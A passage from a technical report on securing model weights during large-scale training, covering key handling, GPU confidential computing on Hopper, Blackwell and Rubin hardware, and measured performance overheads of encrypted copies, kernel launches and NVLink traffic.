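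This kind of recovery also bypasses the HSM, because the new server receives its weights without needing a data key. The healthy servers control who gets the weights, so they would have to check the new server's attestation, or a certificate from the key service, and encrypt the transfer.

### Changing the number of GPUs

If too few spare servers are available, the run may have to continue on a smaller cluster, for example with 60 copies of the model instead of 64. The software then divides each pipeline stage's training state into 60 parts instead of 64, so each new part overlaps two of the old files. The remaining 960 servers each request two keys, which takes about two seconds in total at 1,000 requests a second. Changing the number of pipeline stages would also move layers between servers, and each server might need many more files.

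Encrypting files in small pieces helps here because a server can fetch and check only the pieces it needs.

The harder problem is deciding which servers may unwrap which keys. The owner could normally let each server unwrap only the data key for its own position, so that an intruder on one server could decrypt only that server's part of each checkpoint. Resharding requires servers to open one another's files, so the owner would have to relax this rule. Relaxing it for a few minutes with a quorum's approval would be safer than giving every server permanent access to all the keys. Alternatively, a few tightly controlled machines could rewrite the checkpoint in the new layout.

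### Copies for evaluation and deployment

Researchers usually want to evaluate a model while it is still training. The evaluation machines don't need the optimiser's statistics, so a program inside a TEE can extract the 16-bit weights and encrypt them as a separate 2 TB copy. This copy should have its own data keys, wrapped under an evaluation key instead of the run key, so that an intruder on an evaluation machine can't decrypt the training checkpoints.

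The intruder may not need to, because the evaluation copy contains the whole model. With 192 GB of memory per GPU, as in the 480-GPU run, two eight-GPU servers could hold all the weights. An intruder would have to break into 16 training servers to get the same weights from memory. Evaluation machines therefore need protection at least as strong as the training cluster's, although researchers often want to log in to them and change the code they run.

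Existing tools for distributing finished models could help with these copies. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for weights, and reports moderate extra time for saving and loading. In the largest test, a model that used about 66 GB of accelerator memory took 112 seconds in total to load. At that rate, the illustrative model would take nearly an hour. Much of the 112 seconds may be unrelated to encryption, since a single core can decrypt 66 GB in about five seconds.

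If researchers tested one checkpoint a day and kept every copy, they would have 90 complete models in storage by the end of the run. If each copy were encrypted with its own evaluation key, the owner could make that copy unreadable after testing by destroying the key.

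## Protecting weights in use inside a server

When a server loads a checkpoint, it decrypts its share of the weights with a data key that the HSM has unwrapped. After that, the HSM no longer protects them. The weights are in the memory of a confidential virtual machine and still have to reach the GPUs over PCIe, a link that the cloud operator can tap. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the processor and the GPUs protect the weights with temporary keys and access controls built into the hardware.

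### From processor memory to GPU memory

The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An AES engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it as it is read back, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how NVIDIA's confidential computing works from the company's open-source drivers and patents and from experiments on an H100 GPU.

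The GPU can't read this private memory either. Intel's and AMD's processors let devices reach only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, and anyone who controls the host can read those pages too. The weights therefore have to cross shared memory in encrypted form:

1. At start-up, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive a separate key from it for each kind of traffic. An H100 uses 44 of these keys, of which 32 protect bulk copies.
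2. To send weights to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts them with AES-GCM and places the result in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory set aside for this purpose.
3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the encrypted weights over PCIe, checks their tag and decrypts them into a protected region of the GPU's memory.
4. Weights that leave the GPU, for example for a checkpoint, take the same route in reverse.

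Each end counts the messages and derives its nonces from the count. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the tag no longer matches because the receiver's counter has advanced. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so the owner doesn't need to back them up or store them in the HSM.

TDISP, a standard for admitting devices to a TEE, would remove the need for bounce buffers. But Gu and colleagues report that Hopper GPUs (such as the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell GPUs (such as the B200 and B300) still used them with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

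The processor also sends the GPU commands, such as to copy data or run a kernel (here, a small program that runs on the GPU, not the core of the operating system). An attacker who could change these commands might make the GPU do the wrong work or skip some of it, so confidential computing has to protect commands as well as data. In the parts of the driver that Gu and colleagues could inspect, the software signs or encrypts the commands, and the GPU checks them before acting.

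### Why GPU memory is walled off

The weights are unencrypted once they reach an H100's memory. The memory chips share a package with the processor chip, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the dense wiring inside, which would probably destroy the GPU. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model and relies on access control.

Normally, administrators on the host can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks that access. The GPU's arithmetic units can reach only protected memory, and the copy engines encrypt whatever they move out of it. A faulty or malicious kernel therefore can't write readable weights straight into the host's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the GPU closes the remote-management and debugging connections that could expose a customer's data.

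This does not stop an intruder who has taken over the virtual machine itself. The virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues treat the GPU as compromised whenever the virtual machine is.

Leaving the memory unencrypted also keeps it fast, which matters because a GPU reads its weights many times in each training step. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured how confidential computing affects speed on a B300. Matrix multiplication ran at 1,570 trillion operations a second with confidential computing and 1,574 trillion without it, a loss of about 0.2%. GPU memory speed fell 9% in another test, and the paper doesn't explain why. Yin and Wang ran most tests only once, so small differences may be noise.

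Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 introduced memory encryption, but no B100 was available for testing. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that memory stays unencrypted on both GPUs tested, the B300 and the H200. An owner who worries about attackers with laboratory equipment should ask NVIDIA.

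### What outsiders can check

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register space from the host, four bytes at a time. About 8% of the 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value with confidential computing off, compared with only 1,042 reads with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what those remaining registers do, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they reveal anything useful.

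The researchers then looked at six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found weaknesses in several:

- On the route for management commands, the driver encrypts the contents but not the headers. Someone on the host could watch when commands run and could reorder, repeat or drop them. The headers are also easy to find, because the table that lists their addresses starts with its own address.
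- Some transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so their timing reveals something about their size.
- When the GPU wipes freed memory, it checks that the command is genuine, but nothing protects the signal that reports the wipe as finished. An attacker could tamper with that signal.

None of these weaknesses exposes the weights. At worst, they might help an operator disrupt the computation or work out what kind it is. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

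The weights travel over the sixth route, which runs through CUDA, the closed-source NVIDIA software that programs use to control the GPU. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request the keys for bulk copies and inferred that it encrypts weights in the way described above, but they rated the route's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

Two later measurements support their inference. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU and monitored the virtual machine's encryption library, which decrypted 8.44 GiB in pieces of about 517 KB. Yin and Wang turned off the processor's AES instructions in the same library, and transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. The bulk copies are therefore encrypted, although neither test could show that every sensitive byte is.

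The firmware inside the GPU is harder to check. Attestation proves that a GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA signed, but outsiders can't read the code. Gu and colleagues also tested only one H100 at a time, and their reading of the driver suggests that NVIDIA has since moved some security functions to a different processor within the GPU. Someone would have to repeat their work on an eight-GPU Blackwell server before an owner could rely on the findings for that hardware.

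### Other makers' accelerators

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's TEE as the only accelerator TEE arriving on a large scale. Researchers have also designed TEEs for other AI chips, and Gu and colleagues note that researchers can usually change the hardware of those chips more freely than that of commercial GPUs.

An owner who trains on AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs would need the same protections from those makers: a barrier around the accelerator's memory, an encrypted link to the processor and a signed report from the accelerator. AMD's SEV-SNP covers only the processor and its memory, so using it doesn't ensure that the accelerator protects the weights.

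### What copying costs

Three companies that sell confidential computing published detailed measurements of Blackwell GPUs in 2026. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested a server with eight B200s, Verma and Drean of Tinfoil tested eight B300s and eight H200s, and Yin and Wang of Phala tested B300s, an H200 and a cheaper Blackwell card. All three teams used Intel's TDX. The companies have a commercial reason to make the overhead look low, but each also published some unflattering results.

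| Test | GPU | Confidential computing off | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit one kernel (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Submit one kernel (Verma and Drean) | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| Copy to GPU (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Copy to GPU from pinned memory (Verma and Drean) | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Copy to GPU from ordinary memory (Verma and Drean) | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |
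| Copy to GPU, one CUDA context (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Copy to GPU, several processes (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s |

Asad and Grunseid report two copying speeds, 3.5 GB/s and about 10 GB/s, and the table uses the lower one. Verma and Drean's results also varied, from 4 to 11 GB/s, so the speed probably depends heavily on how a program makes the copy.

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) also reports slowdowns, with encryption at only 3.36 GB/s, copies up to 19.7 times slower and kernel launches up to 5.3 times slower. These are worst-case figures from the University of Virginia, which does not sell confidential-computing products. NVIDIA names slower work submission and lower transfer speed as the two main overheads of confidential computing on Blackwell.

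Using more processor threads within a single CUDA context, the working environment that a program sets up on a GPU, doesn't speed up the copies. Asad and Grunseid got 10.2 GB/s with one thread and with four, and only 5.4 GB/s with 16. Yin and Wang found that each context gets its own limited share of the encrypted channels, so opening more contexts raised the total speed to more than 60% of normal.

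Opening contexts is slow, though. Creating eight took 5.2 seconds, and removing them took 3.9 seconds. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 59 GiB model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by preparing contexts in advance. A training cluster would benefit from this at every restart, when all its GPUs are idle until the weights load.

Engineers may also have to stop using pinned memory, a common optimisation. The operating system doesn't move data held in pinned memory, so the GPU can normally fetch it directly. With confidential computing, the GPU can't do this. Pinned memory then loses about four-fifths of its speed and becomes slower than ordinary memory. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimised pinned memory for confidential use.

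This matters little for most of a training run, because the weights stay on the GPUs. The text for one step of the illustrative run, 10 million tokens at four bytes each, is only 40 MB across the whole cluster. In the training tests in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), data moved from the processor to the GPUs only once, at the start.

The overhead would be much higher if the GPUs ran short of memory and the software kept the weights in CPU memory. A whole step takes 12 seconds, and moving 15.6 GB of weights into each GPU and back out at every step would take 0.6 seconds at 51.6 GB/s, 3.1 seconds at 10 GB/s and 8.9 seconds at 3.5 GB/s.

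Unified virtual memory, an NVIDIA feature that automatically moves data between the processor and the GPU whenever either needs it, is riskier still. Yang and Jog (2026) explain in *LÆGIS* that the driver fetches missing data only after the GPU tries to access it, which adds significant delays. In their earlier study with Sonji, some kernels ran up to 164,000 times slower with this feature under confidential computing. A training team should make sure its software never falls back on unified virtual memory.

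Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing itself reserves only 700 MB of GPU memory on a B200, less than 0.4% of the 183 GB available, and that the amount doesn't grow with the workload.

### Kernel launches and CUDA graphs

Asad and Grunseid's figures show an overhead of about 12 microseconds per kernel launch with one GPU. In an eight-GPU confidential partition, they measured about 31 microseconds per launch, which could be either the total launch time or the overhead. Verma and Drean also found that launch overhead doubled when they moved from one Blackwell GPU to several, but they saw no such increase on Hopper. A server for large training runs normally uses all eight GPUs together, so 31 microseconds is the safer figure for planning.

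A few extra microseconds per kernel launch can slow text generation considerably, because each new token requires hundreds of short kernels. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates this work, with 181 launches per token step. Confidential computing increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, a factor of about 2.4.

They then used a CUDA graph, which records a fixed sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command, so the processor no longer had to submit each kernel separately. The step took 2,589 microseconds with confidential computing and 2,500 without, a ratio of 1.04. The GPU did the same arithmetic with and without the graph, so almost all the earlier slowdown came from how the processor submitted the work.

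Their simple rule of 12 microseconds per launch doesn't quite fit this test, where the extra 3,714 microseconds over 181 launches average about 20 microseconds each.

Real software also benefits less than the test program. Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a widely used inference program that breaks its graph at every attention layer. Throughput fell from 1,772 tokens a second without confidential computing to 1,179 with it. Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, close to what 185 launches would add at 12 microseconds each.

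Yin and Wang disagree that launches cause most of this loss. When they profiled a larger model in vLLM, nearly all the lost time appeared in 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each 44 times slower than normal. But rewriting those copies hardly helped. Throughput recovered only when they stopped vLLM from overlapping its copies with other work. It rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without confidential computing. Some of the time the profiler assigned to the copies may have been spent waiting for something else.

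The cause of the slow launches is also uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute them to an encrypted channel to the GPU's control processor. Gu and colleagues found such a channel, but only the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel uses it, and they couldn't see how the closed-source CUDA software launches GPU kernels. Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from preparation before encryption and said only NVIDIA could explain it. If they are right, a new driver or firmware version might remove much of the delay.

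### Which results carry over to training

A slow launch delays the GPU only if the GPU runs out of work before the next command arrives. In Asad and Grunseid's test program, kernels ran for about 14 microseconds on average, so even a small delay left the GPU idle. Training processes far more tokens at once, so its kernels run much longer.

Suppose each GPU in the illustrative run executes 20,000 kernels in a 12-second step. The kernels would last 600 microseconds on average, so a processor that needs 31 microseconds to submit each one could easily keep the GPU supplied. Even if none of the submissions overlapped with the GPU's work, they would add up to about 0.6 seconds, or 5% of the step. The actual delay should be well below that, but not zero, because the step would include some groups of very short kernels, for example when the optimiser updates many small tensors.

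Inference tests support this reasoning. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on an H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and fell as both grew, because arithmetic took up more of the time. Training is at the low-penalty end of that range. Fine-tuning methods that update only a few weights have a higher penalty because they do less arithmetic per command.

CUDA graphs can still help with the short kernels. A graph has to repeat the same operations on data of the same size, which suits a dense model trained on batches of constant shape. It is harder to use with a mixture-of-experts model, where the number of tokens sent to each expert keeps changing.

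Copies that block the program should also matter less in training than in inference. In all three companies' tests, programs stopped to wait for copies that should have run in the background. An inference program reads back a token every few milliseconds, so it stops often. A training program may need to read back only a few numbers at each step, such as the current error. Large background copies, such as checkpoints or batches of images and video, are a bigger concern for training.

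CUDA graphs do nothing for the traffic between GPUs, which Asad and Grunseid blame for all the slowdown in their own training tests.

### Working without a profiler

Engineers tune a large training run by measuring how long each kernel takes and whether the GPUs exchange data while they compute. If a small fault on one GPU stretches every step from 12 seconds to 13, the cluster loses as much work as if about 630 of its 8,192 GPUs were switched off.

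Confidential computing makes many of the usual tools for finding such a fault unavailable or unreliable. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs but no longer traces work on the GPU. CUDA events, which programs use to time that work, become unreliable and sometimes return negative durations.

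Unreliable timing can slow the run and hide the reason. Some software includes an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. With bad timings, it may choose a slow version without warning. Asad and Grunseid solved this by having the autotuner read the GPU's global clock, which still works.

NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. The owner's key-release policy should block the release of keys for the real weights to any GPU in this mode, because the counters reopen the side channel. Engineers could instead use the mode to profile a model of the same shape with random weights on a few separate servers. Speed depends very little on the values of the weights, so most of what they learn would apply to the real run.

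A small test cluster won't reproduce faults that appear only at full scale or on one particular machine. Engineers can still investigate these faults by timing operations on the processor, which is how Yin and Wang found the slow copies. They can also have every server record how long each part of a step takes. The operator can learn something about the computation from these records if they leave the TEE unencrypted, so the servers should encrypt them like any other output.

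One such fault comes from confidential computing itself. Asad and Grunseid found that programs using several CUDA contexts at once could leave a GPU running more slowly while it appeared fully busy. In one early test, this made a 2% slowdown look like 16%. Loaders that open many contexts to speed up copying might cause the same problem. Asad and Grunseid cleared the fault by rebooting, but a training server that reboots has to pass attestation again and request its data key before it can rejoin the run.

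## Encrypted traffic between GPUs and what it does to training speed

The GPUs in a training server exchange far more data with each other than with the CPU. In the illustrative run, each GPU sends about 450 GB to its neighbours over NVLink in every 12-second step, based on the assumptions at the end of this section. Most of that is activations, but in some layouts gradients and weights cross NVLink too. Activations also need protection, because someone who records enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could train a copy of it.

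NVLink runs outside the GPU packages, so the memory firewall described above doesn't cover it. NVIDIA has protected it differently in each generation of hardware, with different effects on speed.

### A ring of three GPUs

Most of the traffic comes from all-reduce operations. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, usually performs them by passing data around a ring. Suppose GPUs A, B and C each hold three gradients and need the sum of each one across all three GPUs. A sends to B, B sends to C, and C sends to A.

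| After step | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| 1 | 1, 2, **303** | **11**, 20, 30 | 100, **220**, 300 |
| 2 | 1, **222**, 303 | 11, 20, **333** | **111**, 220, 300 |
| 3 | **111**, 222, 303 | 11, **222**, 333 | 111, 220, **333** |
| 4 | 111, 222, **333** | **111**, 222, 333 | 111, **222**, 333 |

In steps 1 and 2, called scatter-reduce, each GPU sends one number to the next GPU, which adds it to its own. Each GPU then holds one finished total. In steps 3 and 4, called all-gather, the GPUs pass the totals around until each GPU has all three. In real training, each number in the table would be a chunk of several megabytes.

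With *n* GPUs, the ring takes *n* − 1 steps of each kind, and each GPU sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the data, or 1.75 times for eight GPUs.

If the links are untrusted, every step needs encryption. In step 1, A encrypts its number with a key it shares with B and attaches a tag. B checks the tag and decrypts the number before adding it, because it can't add an AES-encrypted number to a plain one. Meanwhile, B encrypts a number of its own for C. The all-gather steps take the same work even though the totals no longer change, because each pair of neighbours has its own key. A has to decrypt the total it gets from C and encrypt it again for B.

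Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California counted these operations in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. In each step, every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. One all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, so *k* of them require

2 × 2(*n* − 1) × *k* = 4*k*(*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations on each GPU. The ring of three above needs eight.

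The number of all-reduces, *k*, depends on how the software groups the gradients. PyTorch, a training framework, collects them in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket fills, without waiting for the backward pass to finish. Most of the communication therefore overlaps with computation, but a bigger model fills more buckets. Lee and colleagues counted five all-reduces per training step for ResNet-50, a small image classifier, and 142 for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On four GPUs, that makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 operations for ResNet-50 and 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

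### An estimate from emulated encryption

Lee and colleagues then timed six models under data parallelism, with a whole copy of the model on each GPU. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, it made a step 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2 XL, where encryption took up 98.8% of the step. Without encryption, communication between GPUs took at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's step.

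Larger buckets helped greatly. The table shows the paper's measurements for GPT-2 XL, with the time for one default-sized transfer set to 1. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Bucket setting | Actual size | Transfers per step | Encryption cost per transfer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
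| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

A transfer nearly six times the default size took only 24% longer to encrypt, so most of the encryption time at the default setting was a fixed overhead per transfer. At 800 MB, the GPU could no longer do all the work in parallel, and the total time rose again. At the 400 MB setting, training GPT-2 XL with encryption took 3.03 times as long as without it on four GPUs, and 1.62 times as long on two.

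Larger buckets clearly speed up encrypted training, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because some of these figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports that larger buckets made the encrypted four-GPU run 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of about 5.7, not 3.03. Nine transfers of 430 MB total only 3.9 GB, while every other row of the table totals at least 6 GB.

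NCCL can arrange the GPUs as a tree instead of a ring. The GPUs in the middle of the tree must decrypt data from two others and encrypt the sum for a third, while the rest wait. In the same tests, the tree took 1.81 times as long overall as the ring.

The study's main limitation is that it didn't use real encrypted links. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential computing with several GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt the data and compute the tags. They checked these programs against a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times agreed to within 16% for the two image models and differed by 1.3% on average for the language models. This check covered only the connection between the GPU and the CPU, because a single GPU sends nothing over NVLink.

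### Training on real hardware

The last section covered tests of single servers by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean. Both pairs also measured training on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report the increase in step time, while Verma and Drean report the loss in throughput, so the table converts each result to both measures.

| Training test | GPUs | Longer steps | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
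| 41B dense model, 16-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200 | 13% | 12% |
| 41B dense model, FP8 (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200 | 24% | 19% |
| 43B mixture-of-experts model (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200 | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning (Verma and Drean) | 8 H200 | 22% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA (Verma and Drean) | 8 H200 | 48% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning (Verma and Drean) | 8 B300 | 27% | 21% |
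| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA (Verma and Drean) | 8 B300 | 42% | 30% |

FP8 is an 8-bit number format that can speed up matrix multiplication. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights of a finished model, while LoRA freezes them and trains small extra matrices.

Asad and Grunseid trained their models with the Megatron framework. They split the dense model eight ways with tensor parallelism and divided the other model's experts among the eight GPUs. The 16-bit dense model took 15.8 seconds per step with confidential computing and 13.95 without it.

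Verma and Drean used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel to run each test once with confidential computing and once without. They took the median speed, usually over 80 to 100 steps. They attribute LoRA's larger slowdown to its lighter computation. The illustrative run updates every weight, so full fine-tuning is the better comparison.

Both teams also tested NVLink on its own. These are Asad and Grunseid's results for four B200s:

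| NVLink test | Confidential computing off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Short write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper's table lists the loss as 10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, which doesn't match the speeds next to it. Using the 10% figure would underestimate the effect on all-reduce by more than a third. Large direct copies between GPUs lost 11 to 12% of their speed when the GPU's copy engines moved the data and 18% when its arithmetic units did.

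Even the unencrypted all-reduce was slow for this hardware. NVIDIA gives a Blackwell GPU's NVLink bandwidth as 1,800 GB/s, or 900 GB/s in each direction. Small messages or the software's settings may have limited the speed in the test, and encryption could have a different effect at higher speeds.

Verma and Drean found that large transfers on Blackwell kept 89% of their normal bandwidth. They also found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange of up to 1 MB, which roughly agrees with the extra 11 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's test of short writes.

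### Why the emulation was so much slower

These measurements allow an estimate of how much encryption would have slowed the emulated GPT-2 XL run on real links. On four GPUs, 142 all-reduces of six steps each require 852 rounds of exchanges. A fixed delay of 15 microseconds per round adds about 13 milliseconds. Moving about 6.2 GB of gradients at 156 GB/s instead of 185 GB/s adds another 6 milliseconds.

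The fastest model in the study took about 200 milliseconds per step without encryption. If GPT-2 XL took at least that long, the extra 19 milliseconds would lengthen its step by at most about 10%. The emulation instead made the step 41.6 times as long. That works out to nearly 10 extra milliseconds per exchange, hundreds of times the delay on real hardware.

This is a crude estimate, but a gap of that size must come mostly from the emulation. Lee and colleagues' encryption programs ran on the GPU's arithmetic units, where they competed with training. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

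The choice of model also raised the figure. GPT-2 XL nearly filled each GPU's memory, so each GPU could process only one example per step, but the GPUs still had to exchange about 6 GB of gradients after each step. ResNet-50 processed 1,024 images per step and slowed by a factor of only 3.3 on four GPUs. Large training runs process many more tokens per byte exchanged than the GPT-2 XL test did.

The formula is still useful for counting encryptions, and sending fewer, larger messages still helps because real hardware also has a fixed delay per exchange. But the slowdowns of 8.68 and 41.6 times shouldn't be used to budget for a real cluster.

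### What remains unexplained

The two sets of real measurements also differ. Steps were 27% longer in full fine-tuning on Blackwell, about twice the effect on Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit dense model. The tests used different models, frameworks and GPUs, and Verma and Drean didn't measure how much of their slowdown came from slow kernel launches, copies or NVLink.

Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode doesn't encrypt NVLink, but Verma and Drean measured a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on H200s, almost the same as on Blackwell. They conclude that most of the delay comes from work the GPU's secure firmware does before each exchange, and that only NVIDIA can say what this work is. If they are right, faster encryption circuits wouldn't remove that part of the delay. The full fine-tuning run on H200s also lost 18% of its throughput, even though the links were unencrypted.

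Asad and Grunseid attribute their training slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. Their evidence is indirect because confidential computing disables the profiling that would show where the time went. They found that matrix multiplication and GPU memory ran at normal speed, and that the GPUs drew less power with confidential computing on, which is consistent with them spending more time waiting.

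Slower links alone don't seem to explain the whole loss. The 16-bit dense model's step grew by 1.85 seconds. A fall from 185 to 156 GB/s makes communication take 19% longer, so to cause that whole increase, the GPUs would have had to spend about 10 seconds of the original 13.95-second step waiting for one another. But the step's arithmetic would take about 5.6 seconds even at the speed Yin and Wang measured for plain matrix multiplication on a B300, which brings the total to about 15.6 seconds, longer than the step itself. The fixed delay per exchange, the slower kernel launches or the loss of multicast, described below, probably accounts for the rest.

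Their explanation for FP8 has a similar problem. They suggest that FP8 shortens the step, so encrypted communication takes up a larger share of it, but in their test without confidential computing, the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 16-bit one. Converting numbers to FP8 may have added many short kernels, each with its own launch delay, but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, a team that plans to train in FP8 should measure the slowdown on its own software.

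### NVLink protection in three generations

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs with 4 switches | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA |
| NVLink traffic in confidential mode | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to press reports |
| Switches can add up GPUs' data in confidential mode | Yes | No | Not stated |

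Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVLink switches in a server to one confidential virtual machine and encrypts only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. It works only on air-cooled servers with exactly this arrangement, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The switches handle unencrypted data, so attestation has to cover them as well as the GPUs.

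Protected PCIe should stop a cloud operator who controls the host's software, but not someone who taps the links between GPUs, which Hopper doesn't encrypt. An owner worried about physical tapping shouldn't train on Hopper unless guards and locked rooms can make up for the missing encryption.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but working support took a while to arrive. In the forum thread, one user reported that NVLink didn't appear in an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine, and a user later confirmed that it worked, fully encrypted, with driver version 590. The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had put the feature into production on B200 servers, and called itself one of the first to do so. It claimed near-native performance but published no measurements.

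Encrypting the links also affects what the switches can do. Normally, an NVLink switch can do part of an all-reduce itself. Each GPU sends its data to the switch once, and the switch adds everything up and returns the total to all the GPUs. This feature is usually called multicast, after the sending part. With eight GPUs, each one sends its data once instead of 1.75 times, which is 43% less traffic. The switch also does the additions, which frees the GPUs' arithmetic units for other training work.

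Verma and Drean explain that NVIDIA put Blackwell's switches outside the trusted hardware, whereas Hopper's are inside it. In confidential mode, Blackwell's switches therefore can't read the numbers the GPUs send, so they can't add them. Blackwell turns multicast off in this mode, and the GPUs go back to passing encrypted data among themselves. This is more secure, because an attacker who compromises a switch gets only encrypted data, but a driver update is unlikely to restore the lost speed.

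The loss can also affect other parts of a program. Some kernels combine an all-reduce with the next calculation, and Asad and Grunseid found one such kernel that stopped working because it relied on multicast, so the software fell back on slower, separate operations. NVIDIA has since changed the inference program SGLang so that the combined kernel can use ordinary shared GPU memory instead. A training team should check its own software for the same problem.

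### What NVIDIA claims for Rubin

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack that it describes as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The rack gives each GPU 3,600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as Blackwell. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every connection among its GPUs and CPUs, but VentureBeat was repeating NVIDIA's claims and did not test them.

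NVIDIA also claims that Rubin's switches can cut all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and tensor-parallel running time by up to 20%, depending on the model and the software. The 50% is plausible because each GPU in a large ring all-reduce sends nearly twice the size of the data, and with the switches it would send the data only once. But NVIDIA doesn't say whether the switches can do this in confidential mode. They could if they are trusted again, as they were in Hopper. NVIDIA's work on attesting a rack's switches along with its GPUs and CPUs suggests that they might be, but doesn't confirm it.

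NVIDIA's product page advertises "near-native performance" for the whole rack and up to 98% of the speed of unprotected systems. The 98% figure comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which tested a large model on Blackwell B300s, not on Rubin. The tests covered only inference. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 settings, and by 2% or less in only two of them.

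The independent tests described above cover Hopper and Blackwell, so they can't confirm any of the claims about Rubin. Doubling the bandwidth should reduce the time spent moving encrypted data, but it wouldn't shorten a fixed delay in the firmware. An owner who plans to train on Rubin should ask NVIDIA for training measurements with confidential computing on, and ask whether the switches can still add up data in that mode.

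A larger protected group can also let an intruder steal more of the model at once. In the illustrative run, a rack of 72 GPUs would hold nine servers' shares, or nine sixteenths of the weights. With up to 288 GB of memory per GPU, the rack would have nearly 21 TB, enough for the whole 14 TB training state. If one set of software controls the whole rack, an intruder who takes over that software gets at least half the model.

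### Choosing a layout with less traffic

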